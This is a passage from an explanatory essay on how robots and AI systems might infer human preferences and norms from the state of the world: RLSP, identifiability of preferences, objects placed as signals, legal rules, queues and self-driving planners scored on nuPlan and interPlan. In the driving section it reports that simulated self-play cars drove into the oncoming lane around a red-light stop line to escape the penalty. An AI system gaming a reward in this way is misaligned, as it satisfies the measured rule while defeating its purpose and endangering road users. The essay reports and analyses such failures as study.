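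On ordinary running, a cruder method often did better than Deep RLSP. It ignored the past and rewarded the cheetah for staying similar to the observed state. Given one state from a cheetah running backward, the cruder method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. A single state apparently describes running well enough that there is no need to reconstruct how it began. The cruder method failed at balancing a pendulum, scoring 6 out of 1,000 compared with 303 for Deep RLSP.

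Lindner and colleagues took their states from agents already trained in the skill, so these experiments test whether the algorithm can recover a purpose from a state produced in pursuit of it, but leave open whether the state of a real place was produced that way. They also found the backward-running networks hard to train, and for the balancing and jumping skills they simulated at most ten steps of the past, whereas the history of a kitchen goes back years.

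### A world that people have already improved

A recent definition of catastrophe uses the same starting point for a different purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare what happens after somebody deploys an AI agent with two reference values. The baseline value B is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The "orthogonal" value U is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a random rearrangement of the world at every moment. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

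V ≤ ηU + (1 − η)B.

Breaking a vase leaves V slightly below B, which is bad but not catastrophic. Undoing everything that people have built lowers V to U. In a toy world of 48 × 48 squares, U is 0 and B is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. A value of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

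Their larger example comes from the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 things. A random arrangement would almost certainly contain no city, so replacing the player's world with one would destroy nearly everything the player cared about.

This requires a much weaker form of the premise than RLSP does. Marklund and colleagues assume that the city as a whole is far better than a random heap of blocks, which few people would deny of a real city, while RLSP assumes that individual features reflect what somebody wanted. A robot can be confident that a city is worth preserving without knowing whether anyone wants a particular fence.

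### Wanting something and failing to get it

Lindner and colleagues give an example of where the inference goes wrong. Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot would struggle to infer from the mess how clean he wants it. To infer his preferences, the robot needs to know how well he can act on them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of watching Bob can reveal what he wants without further assumptions. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't work out R from p(R) = π, because any reward satisfies the equation if the planner produces π whatever the reward is.

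The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that it doesn't help. "Bob wants nothing and just behaves like this" is about as short as an explanation of his behavior can be. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Then

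(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like a person who pursues the opposite goal but always picks the worst action for achieving it, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

The vase calculation shows the effect if we add a third possible resident, who wants the vase broken but is so inept that it survives 98% of trips. With equal priors, one trip that leaves the vase intact gives "careful" a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98 + 0.30) ≈ 0.43. More such trips raise this toward 0.5 but never above it, because they make indifference less likely without distinguishing the careful resident from the inept one.

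In a less contrived case from the same paper, Alice plays poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and believe that the odds favor her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers.

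Armstrong and Mindermann claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they support this only with informal arguments and a conjecture. One could also use their construction to argue that simplicity will never separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, yet physicists seem to separate them well enough. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying because a robot that got the sign of the person's preferences wrong would work against them.

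The result is less of a problem for RLSP than it might seem, because RLSP already relies on assumptions. It treats Alice as Boltzmann-rational, which rules out the possibility that she is an inept vandal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and conclude that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. The remaining danger is a plausible but wrong assumption, such as that Bob's room is about as tidy as he wants it.

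*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) assumes that any realistic model of human behavior will be somewhat wrong, and examines how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. It cites experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the reward and less wrong models led to smaller ones. It also cites a finding that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In Bob's case, a robot that assumes he has every afternoon free would infer from his messy room that he likes mess, but if he has two jobs and a toddler, the mess is little evidence of what he likes.

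Even in a tidy room, a robot may not know why an object is where it is. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) separates four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits there, it is within easy reach, it is next to things used for the same task, or people would expect to find it there. A planner that weighted these reasons as participants did produced arrangements close to the participants' own. The reason matters most when the robot works somewhere new. If a kettle stands by the window because the socket is there, then in the next house the robot should put it near a socket, even if that is away from the window.

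### Whose preferences a place records

RLSP assumes that one person shaped the room. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people do, and that they constrain one another. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), which describes a tidying robot, notes that household rules are unwritten and may develop through conflict. The place where the pans are kept may therefore reflect the preference of whoever won an argument about it.

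Merging people's preferences into those of one user can hide their disagreements. Housekeep, a dataset for tidying robots, contains many annotators' often conflicting judgments of where household objects may go. To test preference learning, *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) combined these judgments into a single consistent user, who preferred to keep each object in the kind of place annotators had accepted most often. Only that place counted as correct, even when annotators had also accepted other available places. This makes a model easier to score, but a robot that followed the merged preferences would put some objects in the wrong place for a household with minority preferences.

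Some people have much more power than others over the state of a public place. A city may install benches with armrests that stop people from lying down, and an old building may have steps at its entrance and no ramp. A robot that attributed these features to "the people here" would conclude that they don't want anyone to sleep on a bench and don't want wheelchair users inside. Whoever ordered the benches probably does want to prevent sleeping, but a person with nowhere else to sleep doesn't, and there may be nobody who wants to keep wheelchair users out.

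The calculation for the far-away vase also applies here. A wheelchair user who had no say in the design would face the same steps whether or not she wanted a ramp. The steps have likelihood 1 in both cases, so they are no evidence about what she wants, and a robot that reasoned correctly would keep its prior. An algorithm that assumes one person shaped the place would instead attribute the builder's preferences to her.

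Shah and colleagues suggest modeling a place as the work of several people with different goals. The robot would then treat the preferences they all share, such as keeping vases intact, as background conditions for any task. This should work well for vases but less well for steps, which are common because many builders made the same omission. A robot that assumed everybody wanted whatever was widespread would repeat their mistake.

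What the robot does with the inference also matters. It does little harm if it concludes only that it should leave the bench as it is. But a security robot that treated the armrests as a reason to wake someone sleeping on a different bench would extend the preference to a case the armrests don't cover, and would act against a person who had no part in choosing them.

The other reply is to treat the state of a place as one source of evidence among several. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) does this mathematically. It treats the state people left behind as a choice from all the states they could have left, and handles it the same way as other feedback, such as somebody switching the robot off. Shah and colleagues also describe a slower version of RLSP that produces a range of plausible weights instead of a single best guess. A robot could use that range to identify preferences that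 are uncertain or conflict with its instructions, and then ask Alice about them. The tidying robot in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* can decline to place an object. In a home, the robot can then ask the residents. A public square has no equivalent of Alice, so the operator would have to decide who counts as a user of the bench.

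## Objects placed as messages, and the conventions of doors and queues

Someone who sets a chair across an open doorway is usually trying to tell people something. Most people take it to mean "do not enter", even though an adult could move the chair in two seconds. By contrast, Bob's messy room may reveal something about him, but he didn't leave it that way to tell anyone anything.

Psychologists have studied how people interpret both traces and objects placed as messages. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people plans of 23 small rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor, and asked where the person who dropped the crumbs had been going. The answers closely matched those of a model that calculates likely routes through the room and checks which ones cross the crumbs (correlation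 0.94). The crumbs are a trace, whereas a chair placed as a message keeps people out only if they realize that someone put it there for them to see. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, connect the two abilities. People who expect others to draw conclusions from objects can place an object to prompt a conclusion, for instance by leaving a small item on a seat to claim it.

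### Why a chair in a doorway means "keep out"

Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023) turned this idea into a model in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, which is also a chapter of Lopez-Brau's dissertation, *The Social Representation of the Physical World*. The model has two people who never meet. An owner arranges objects near two doors and leaves, and then a visitor arrives and chooses a door. The model builds up their reasoning in four steps:

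1. A visitor who gives no thought to the owner values each door at its reward minus the cost of getting through it. To her, a chair is only an obstacle.
2. An owner who expects this kind of visitor weighs the chance of changing her choice against the effort of moving furniture. If she badly wants to use the door, he has to build a real barricade.
3. A more thoughtful visitor asks what the owner must want if he went to the trouble of putting a chair there. She adds a third term to the value of each door, φ × P, where P is the probability that the owner wants her to use that door and φ is how much she cares about his wishes.
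4. An owner who expects the thoughtful visitor needs only one chair.

The chair can redirect the visitor even if it is easy to move, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the near door is worth 5 to her, the far door is worth 2, and having to move the chair from the near door subtracts 1. If she ignores the owner's wishes, she moves the chair, because 5 − 1 = 4 is more than 2. Now suppose the chair makes her 90% sure that he wants her to use the far door, and that φ, the value she places on doing what he wants, is 10. The far door is then worth 2 + 10 × 0.9 = 11 and the near door 4 + 10 × 0.1 = 5, so she uses the far door. If φ were only 2, the far door would be worth 3.8 and the near door 4.2, so she would move the chair even though she understood the request.

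A robot that reasons this way has to consider how much effort a person would need to get past the chair, rather than how much it would need itself, because the owner chose the chair with people in mind. If a knee-high robot considered only its own effort, it could roll under the seat and miss the request. A robot without arms might treat the route as blocked and ask a passer-by to move the chair.

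Designers have to choose the value of φ because the doorway cannot determine it. They must decide how much weight a robot gives to strangers' requests, including those from people with no right to make them, which a later section covers.

### How well people's judgments fit the model

In the first experiment, 80 people in the United States looked at 27 maps of farms. On each map, a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of her pomegranates to keep hikers away. Half of the participants learned that hikers would mistake the boulders for natural features, and the other half learned that hikers would know the farmer had put them there. Both groups judged how much the farmer thought the hikers liked pomegranates. The second group also judged how cooperative she thought the hikers were.

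If hikers think the boulders are natural, a single boulder suggests that the farmer expects them to have little interest in her fruit. If they know she put the boulders there, then even with one boulder the hikers may be keen on the fruit, and she may be relying on their courtesy. Three boulders suggest that she is not relying on it. Participants reasoned this way, and their average answers correlated with the model's predictions at 0.97, or 0.98 when Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger repeated the experiment. The correlation fell to 0.29 when they removed the hiker's costs from the model, but only to 0.91 when they removed the farmer's. People apparently pay more attention to how much an object is in the way than to how hard it was to put there.

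Participants in this experiment already knew what the farmer wanted, so the experiment shows that people can reason as the model describes, but not that they do so when they come across a chair. Other experiments came closer to that situation by using objects not normally used as signals, such as a plant, a pile of books and a hat. Eighty US participants saw the same object in the middle of one doorway and beside another. When asked at which door someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% chose the obstructed one.

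The researchers then asked other participants what the message was. The table shows how many thought that they should keep out.

| Participants and objects | Object in the doorway | Object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| 160 people in the US, everyday objects | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults, everyday objects | 85.7% | 30.1% |
| 60 people in the US, traffic cones, tape and barrier posts | 100% | 93.3% |

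The Tsimane' farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and have less contact with industrial society, so their answers make it less likely that the effect comes from an American custom about doorways. The two figures for everyday objects beside the door can't be compared directly, because the Tsimane' participants imagined visiting a friend's house and the US participants imagined leaving an office. The Tsimane' participants knew the objects well, and Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger say the result may not extend to entirely new ones.

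The position of cones and tape hardly mattered, because people already knew what these objects meant. A last experiment looked at how an object acquires such a meaning. Its 160 US participants first interpreted an everyday object, such as a plant, in a doorway, and 66% said it meant "keep out". The researchers told every participant that their answer was correct. Participants then saw a door with only a picture on it, which was not an obstacle. If the picture showed the same object, 67.5% thought they should keep out, compared with 43.8% if it showed a different one. One encounter was enough for many people to treat the object as a sign. People who use a building regularly could therefore share a meaning that a newly delivered robot has had no chance to learn.

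All of these questions assumed that somebody had meant something, and most offered only two answers. A robot must first work out whether anyone put the object there on purpose. The model avoids this problem because its visitor knows how the scene looked before the owner changed it. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger point out that a ball in front of a door may have rolled there and a wallet may have fallen out of a pocket. A delivery bag on a doorstep is about as much in the way as a small barrier, but people who recognize it don't take it as a request to stay away. The model also treats a plastic cup on a table the same as an expensive water bottle, although the cup is probably rubbish and the bottle is probably saving someone's place. Telling them apart takes general knowledge about objects, not just estimates of effort.

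### "No vehicles in the park"

A written sign removes some of this guesswork, but the reader still has to work out what the words cover. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. H. L. A. Hart wrote in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that such a rule has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Someone has to decide the doubtful cases because the wording of the rule does not settle them.

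Lon Fuller replied the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that even apparently clear cases depend on what the rule is for. His example is a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man has nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first man is breaking the rule as worded, though it is presumably aimed at people like the second.

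A delivery robot has wheels and a motor and carries goods, as a van does. But it moves at walking pace and can weigh less than a powered wheelchair, which few people would think the sign excludes. Pennsylvania calls such robots "pedestrians", but that may not help, since a park can use "vehicle" in its own sense. Knowing the rule's purpose would help, but the sign doesn't give one, and whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking about robots. A slow robot seems harmless if the rule is meant to protect children from fast traffic, but if it is meant to keep the park quiet, it should exclude a robot that plays a car horn at people, as the ones in Seoul did.

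Hart's distinction suggests that a robot could obey signs in clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person. This could go wrong with Fuller's truck, which a robot that only matches words to objects would classify as a clear case. A detour around the park adds only a few minutes to the delivery robot's trip, so the robot should probably stay out until the park's managers allow it in.

### What a front door permits

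Most front doors have no instructions on them, but American judges have described in some detail what visitors may do there. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police without a warrant walked a drug-sniffing dog up to Joelis Jardines's porch, and the dog signaled that it smelled drugs at the front door. The US Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search because visitors have no permission to do what the officers did.

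Jardines had never told visitors what they could do, but Justice Scalia's majority opinion derives an implicit license from custom. A knocker on the front door counts as an invitation to come up the front path, knock promptly, wait briefly and then leave, unless someone asks the visitor to stay. Scalia notes that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters generally follow these terms without trouble. The license is limited to a purpose as well as a place, so a stranger who explores the front path with a metal detector exceeds it even if he stays on the path.

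Justice Alito, dissenting, agrees that visitors must keep to the usual path, and adds that they may not come in the middle of the night or linger. But he denies that they have to knock, since mail carriers leave things and go, and a driver may walk up to read a house number. He also objects to the majority's limit on a visitor's purpose, because police officers who knock and ask questions are gathering evidence too, and the majority allows that.

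Little of this is visible from the street. The path shows where to walk and the knocker shows what to do on arrival, but neither shows which hours are acceptable or how long "briefly" is. A robot may be lingering if it waits on the porch until the customer comes to unlock its lid.

The case was about police officers, but the judges drew the license from a custom that covers visitors in general, which raises the question of how far it would cover a robot with cameras. A resident who has ordered lunch has expressly invited the robot, at least to deliver it. The implied license matters more on a neighbor's path, which the robot might take by mistake. A robot that keeps to the paving and leaves promptly is much like Alito's mail carrier.

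The majority says that a visitor may discover things while doing what the license allows, but may not enter only to search. By analogy, it seems acceptable for a robot to use the cameras it needs for steering, but not to go up someone's path just to film the porch. A harder case is a robot that delivers lunch and also keeps the video so that its operator can sell it. Scalia inferred the officers' purpose from their visible behavior, but a resident watching the robot can't tell what will happen to the recording.

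Justice Kagan would have reached the same result on privacy grounds. She compares the dog to high-powered binoculars and relies on an earlier ruling about devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home. Ordinary cameras are in general use, but a thermal camera, which could help a robot detect people in the dark, is closer to the device in that ruling.

Scalia quotes an older opinion that a license may come from "the habits of the country", but few habits have formed yet around robots at front doors. The decision also does not cover many of the doors a delivery robot will use. In a commentary also titled *Florida v. Jardines*, the UNC School of Government notes that the license extends only to the front entrance and that the Court did not consider how its ruling would apply to apartments.

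### Recognizing a queue and joining it

According to *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, people can see "at a glance" that others are queuing, and the queue also explains why they are standing together. In one recording, a cleaning robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue, trying to clean the floor there. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back. The robot stops in the gap, everyone stares at it, and after a second or two the woman next in line moves again to give it more room.

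Roboticists have worked on queues for more than twenty years. Nakauchi and Simmons (2002), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, built a robot that could wait in line with people, using the idea of personal space to model how the line was arranged. An ordinary route planner doesn't look for a line. When the researchers behind *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) gave one a goal at the front of a queue, it drove straight there and cut in. Their own planner went to the end of the line instead. They suggest that a robot could find the end by fitting a straight line through the people it detects:

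joining point = x + d·u,

where x is the position of the last person, u is the direction in which the line runs away from the counter, and d is a comfortable distance. A straight line has two ends, so the robot must also know where the counter is. The method would struggle with a queue that bends around a pillar.

*Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) describes a neural network that learns to draw a U-shaped obstacle around a queue on the robot's map. The U is open at the back, so the only route to the counter is a narrow corridor behind the last person. The researchers trained the network on generated maps that varied in the number of people, the spacing between them and how far each stood out of line.

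The network in effect adds imaginary ropes. Real ropes do the same for people by fixing where to enter, which way the line runs and who is next. They don't show what the line is for, whether someone who already has a ticket needs to join it, or whether a newcomer may duck under the ropes and go straight to the counter when the whole zigzag is empty.

In *Where Should I Join?* (2026), a robot receives an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall" and has to identify the right group and a place to stand. The system predicts a range of suitable positions from the group's members, their arrangement and the direction they face, and it updates its goal as the group moves. It is intended for robotic guide dogs and autonomous wheelchairs, whose users would be in the queue themselves. A delivery robot would hold a place for someone who is elsewhere, and the positions of the people in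 line don't show whether they would accept that.

### When people may skip the line

Even the rule that people join a queue at the back has exceptions that nobody posts. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analyzed 301 participants' answers about whether it was acceptable to cut in line in 25 situations at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The people who might cut in line include a deli customer who dropped his soup spoon and needs another, customers who want a refill of tap water or another soda, a technician who has to ask the cashier about a broken oven, and a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar.

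The share of participants who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from one situation to the next. If participants had simply applied the rule against cutting, they would have rejected every case. If they had allowed cutting whenever someone did not want the main service, such as food at the deli, each case would have been clearly acceptable or clearly not.

Participants also rated how much each instance of cutting in line would help or harm the people waiting and the person cutting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut. They were less likely to approve when they thought the people waiting would lose more. The "what if everyone did it" rating was most strongly associated with their verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting made no detectable difference, which is hard to believe in the case of the diabetic customer. The question may partly explain this, since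 some participants apparently thought that people who cut gained little by it. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a follow-up with 403 people that varied how badly off someone would be if they could not cut, which is a better measure of need.

People also judged cutting in line at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that location itself can influence these judgments. But the reasons for cutting also differed between locations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of location from the effect of the reasons.

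Suppose the delivery robot comes to the deli to collect a prepaid meal. Like the man with the spoon, it doesn't need to order anything, and handing over the bag takes the cashier perhaps ten seconds. If one human customer skips the queue, others may not follow, but a company whose robots all run the same software should expect them all to do it. Forty pickups over lunch would take nearly seven minutes of the cashier's time while other people wait. The deli could avoid the problem by putting paid orders on a separate shelf.

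## What lanes, signs and road layout tell a self-driving car

Of all built places, a road should come closest to specifying correct behavior by itself. Lines mark where to drive, signs and lights show who goes first, the same symbols are used across a whole country, and drivers have to pass a test on what they mean. The deli, by comparison, has no floor markings to show who may skip the line.

### What each marking settles

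Road markings and signs deal with position, direction, priority and speed. Each of them also leaves something open.

| Feature | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | Position across the road, and often direction | The gap to the car in front, whether to let someone in |
| Solid center line | Which side to keep to | What to do when a stopped van fills the lane |
| Stop line | Where to stop | Whether to stop, and for how long |
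| Stop or yield sign | Who goes first | How large a gap in the traffic is large enough |
| Traffic light | Whose turn it is | Whether the junction is clear, what to do if the light is off |
| Speed-limit sign | The highest permitted speed | The right speed in fog or beside parked cars |
| Kerb | Where the roadway ends | Whether a car may stop beside it |

Some right-of-way rules are not marked. At small residential junctions in Tartu, Estonia, drivers have to know beforehand to give way to whoever comes from the right.

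Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a detailed digital map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. The cars learned through self-play, which means trial and error among other cars driven by the same software. The map used one kind of line for both stop signs and yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers did not penalize cars for crossing these lines.

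They then tested the cars in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the cars often ran stop signs. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The line on the map showed where to stop but not whether a car always had to.

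Some of the cars also got past red lights by driving around the stop line. In training, a car lost points for crossing the line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line without losing any points. A human driver treats the line as part of a rule about the junction, however far the paint extends.

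The other 84% occurred because the two simulators define running a red light differently. CARLA counts a car as running the light if it has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already passed the stop line. The researchers' simulator penalized a car only for touching the line. Both are plausible interpretations of what a red light forbids, and the stop line does not show which is correct.

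### Roads that slow drivers without a sign

A speed-limit sign works only if drivers notice it and choose to comply, so road engineers have also tried to control speed through the road's layout. *Road user behaviour changes following a self-explaining roads intervention* (Mackie, Charlton and colleagues, 2013) describes self-explaining roads as designs that evoke correct expectations and driving behavior. The idea began in the Netherlands, according to the European Commission's *Self explaining roads*. Each class of road has its own consistent width, markings, signs and lighting, so that drivers recognize the class and know how to behave on it. *Designing Infrastructure to Encourage Safe Behaviour*, from the safety manual of the World Road Association (PIARC), compares this with phones and tablets that people can use without instructions.

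In *Using endemic road features to create self-explaining roads and reduce vehicle speeds*, Charlton, Mackie and colleagues (2010) studied a redesign of streets in a suburb of Auckland, New Zealand. On local streets, the designers removed the road markings and added planting and islands that kept drivers from seeing far ahead. On the busier collector roads, they made the markings clearer, added cycle lanes and improved conditions for pedestrians.

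Three months later, drivers on the local streets were going significantly slower, and speeds on both kinds of road had become more uniform. Crashes reportedly fell by 43% over five years, although some of that drop could be chance in an area this small. The speed result is more convincing because a general slowdown across the suburb would not explain why speeds on the two kinds of road now differed as the designers had intended.

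Part of the effect probably comes from self-protection. A driver who cannot see past a planted island slows down in case there is a child behind it. A self-driving car with a good model of what its sensors can't see might do the same. But a car that takes its speed from a limit stored in its map would drive as it did before the planting. Removing the lines could even make its task harder, because a camera-guided car may use them to stay in position. A car that learned from recordings of people driving on such streets would be more likely to slow down.

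### How far following the lane gets a car

The most direct measurement of what the lane contributes comes from tests of planners. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed after other software has worked out what is around it. The simulator nuPlan tests planners in 15-second scenes taken from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planner controls one car. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or, in the "reactive" version, follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Each scene gets a score:

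score = 100 × (product of penalty factors) × (weighted average of subscores).

The subscores cover progress, time to a possible collision, compliance with the speed limit, and comfort. Each penalty factor is 1 if nothing goes wrong and usually drops to 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against traffic or makes too little progress. A car with an average subscore of 0.9 therefore gets 90 for the scene if nothing goes wrong, or 0 if it hits somebody.

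Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested a planner that does little more than follow the middle of its lane and keep its distance. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car in front and s* is the safe gap. The engineer chooses the exponent δ and a, which limits acceleration. With δ = 4, a car on an empty road at half its target speed accelerates at about 94% of a. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car slows down.

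The planner, called PDM-Closed, applies this formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: the lane center and one meter to either side. It simulates these 15 options for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the option with the best score. If it predicts a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. It cannot change lanes. Dauner and colleagues tested it in 1,118 scenes against other planners, including some "learned" planners, which learn to drive from recordings of human driving.

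| Planner | Reactive traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 |
| IDM alone | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner tested | 72 | 73 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 94 |

The lane center was also a good predictor of where people drive. Dauner and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast a human driver's path over the next eight seconds, using only the lane center and the car's recent motion, with no information about other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100, higher than the more elaborate forecasters in the comparison. Without the lane center, it scored 72. The same network performed poorly when it controlled the car, scoring 54 or less, because its small errors built up until the car left the road.

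Much of PDM-Closed's score of 92 came from sources other than the road. The simulator gave it a perfect map and the exact position of every object, so it didn't have to detect worn lane markings in the rain. Its programmers chose the safe gap, added the emergency brake and ranked options by a method that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring. The benchmark also penalizes driving against the marked direction, so it partly defines correct driving as following the markings.

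The planner also depended on information about other traffic. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that its score in replayed traffic fell from 93 to 41 without predictions of how other road users would move, and rose only to 94 with perfect predictions. When Dauner and colleagues removed forecasting, the score in reactive traffic fell by just six points, so the two groups probably removed different things. A planner that ignored other vehicles entirely would soon hit one, but crude predictions seem to be enough for ordinary scenes.

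### When something blocks the lane

nuPlan contains few surprises. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, searched the same 1,118 scenes for ones in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. They found 51. Faults in the simulation accounted for 28 of these and basic driving mistakes for another 13, and not one involved negotiating a lane change with other drivers.

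The interPlan benchmark makes nuPlan scenes harder by adding parked cars, cones, crashed vehicles, pedestrians or new destinations. It has 80 scenes of eight types. Its scoring also differs from nuPlan's. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0, and completed lane changes count toward the average. At accidents and in overtaking scenes, interPlan does not penalize driving against the traffic, because the car has to use the oncoming lane.

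PDM-Closed scored only 42, though it still did better than the seven other existing planners Hallgarten and colleagues tested. They also tried adding a language model, Llama-7B. Once a second, the model received a description of the scene and picked a maneuver, such as merging, overtaking or waiting, which PDM-Closed then carried out.

| Scene | PDM-Closed | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
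| Construction zone | 18 | 27 |
| Accident | 0 | 20 |
| Pedestrians stepping into the road | 48 | 48 |
| Parked car with room to squeeze past | 74 | 93 |
| Parked car that blocks the lane | 9 | 28 |
| Lane change in light traffic | 62 | 81 |
| Lane change in medium traffic | 62 | 48 |
| Lane change in heavy traffic | 62 | 80 |
| All scenes | 42 | 53 |

The language model helped overall, but it often left the car stuck by switching repeatedly between overtaking and waiting. A larger version of the same model scored only 48.

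The 42 is generous in one respect. PDM-Closed earned 62 in the lane-change scenes without once reaching the required lane, because it still got credit for comfort and safety. In another respect the score is harsh, since many of the scenes require maneuvers that PDM-Closed cannot make by design. The drop from 92 to 42 shows that a lane-follower needs a usable lane, but it gives no estimate of how often real lanes are usable. (Robotaxis have had their own trouble at road closures, which a later section describes.)

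Later work has superseded both results. On the ordinary nuPlan scenes, the learned planner in *CaRL* (2025) scored about 91 in both kinds of traffic, nearly the same as PDM-Closed. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple reactive traffic with more realistic drivers, rule-based planners lost their advantage.

On interPlan, the biggest improvement came from better rules. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed so that it could change lanes, look for new paths at every step and relax some of its rules when blocked. The new planner, RAD, scored 72, or 74 when combined with a language model. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in benchmarks is geometric, meaning that the car needs more paths to choose from rather than a deeper understanding of the scene.

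This gives some support to the idea that the road supplies most of the answer, because the neighboring lanes were already on the map. But when RAD detects a blockage, it also reduces its penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the drivable area. A programmer had to decide that a blocked lane justifies this, because the rule can't be read from the cones or the center line.

Learned planners have gained less. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained one against simulated drivers that try to cause trouble. It scored 46 to PDM-Closed's 42 on the version of interPlan closest to the original, but 59 to PDM-Closed's 70 on a fuller version.

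When Nie and colleagues put PDM-Closed among the troublesome drivers, its scores for staying on the road, keeping to the speed limit and driving in the right direction did not change. Its progress score fell from 74.0 to 70.4, and its time-to-collision score fell from 71.0 to 69.5. These drops are small, but they are in the parts of driving that depend on other people and that markings govern least.

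### Rare scenes and costly errors

PDM-Closed's score of 92 partly reflects help from its programmers. Scenes also differ in how often they occur, and errors in how serious they are. The score therefore doesn't show that the road specifies about 92% of correct driving.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report how often rare and difficult situations, such as complicated construction zones or furniture in the road, appeared in 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. After people reviewed these, about 0.03% of the total remained.

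Suppose that a planner scores 92 on ordinary miles and 42 on that 0.03%. Its average is

0.9997 × 92 + 0.0003 × 42 = 91.985.

If the planner scored 0 on every difficult mile, its average would still be 91.97. So a test that sampled miles at random would hardly distinguish a planner that sometimes copes with an accident site from one that never does.

In a hypothetical example, two cars each drive 100,000 miles, of which 30 are difficult. A mistake on an ordinary mile, such as braking too sharply, does 1 unit of harm. A mistake on a difficult mile does 1,000 units on average, because some of these mistakes injure people.

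| | Ordinary miles with a mistake | Difficult miles with a mistake | Miles without a mistake | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0 | 15 | 99.985% | 15,000 |
| Car B | 1,000 | 3 | 98.997% | 4,000 |

Car A drives more miles correctly but does almost four times as much harm. If it relies entirely on markings, they are enough for nearly all of its miles but don't cover the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

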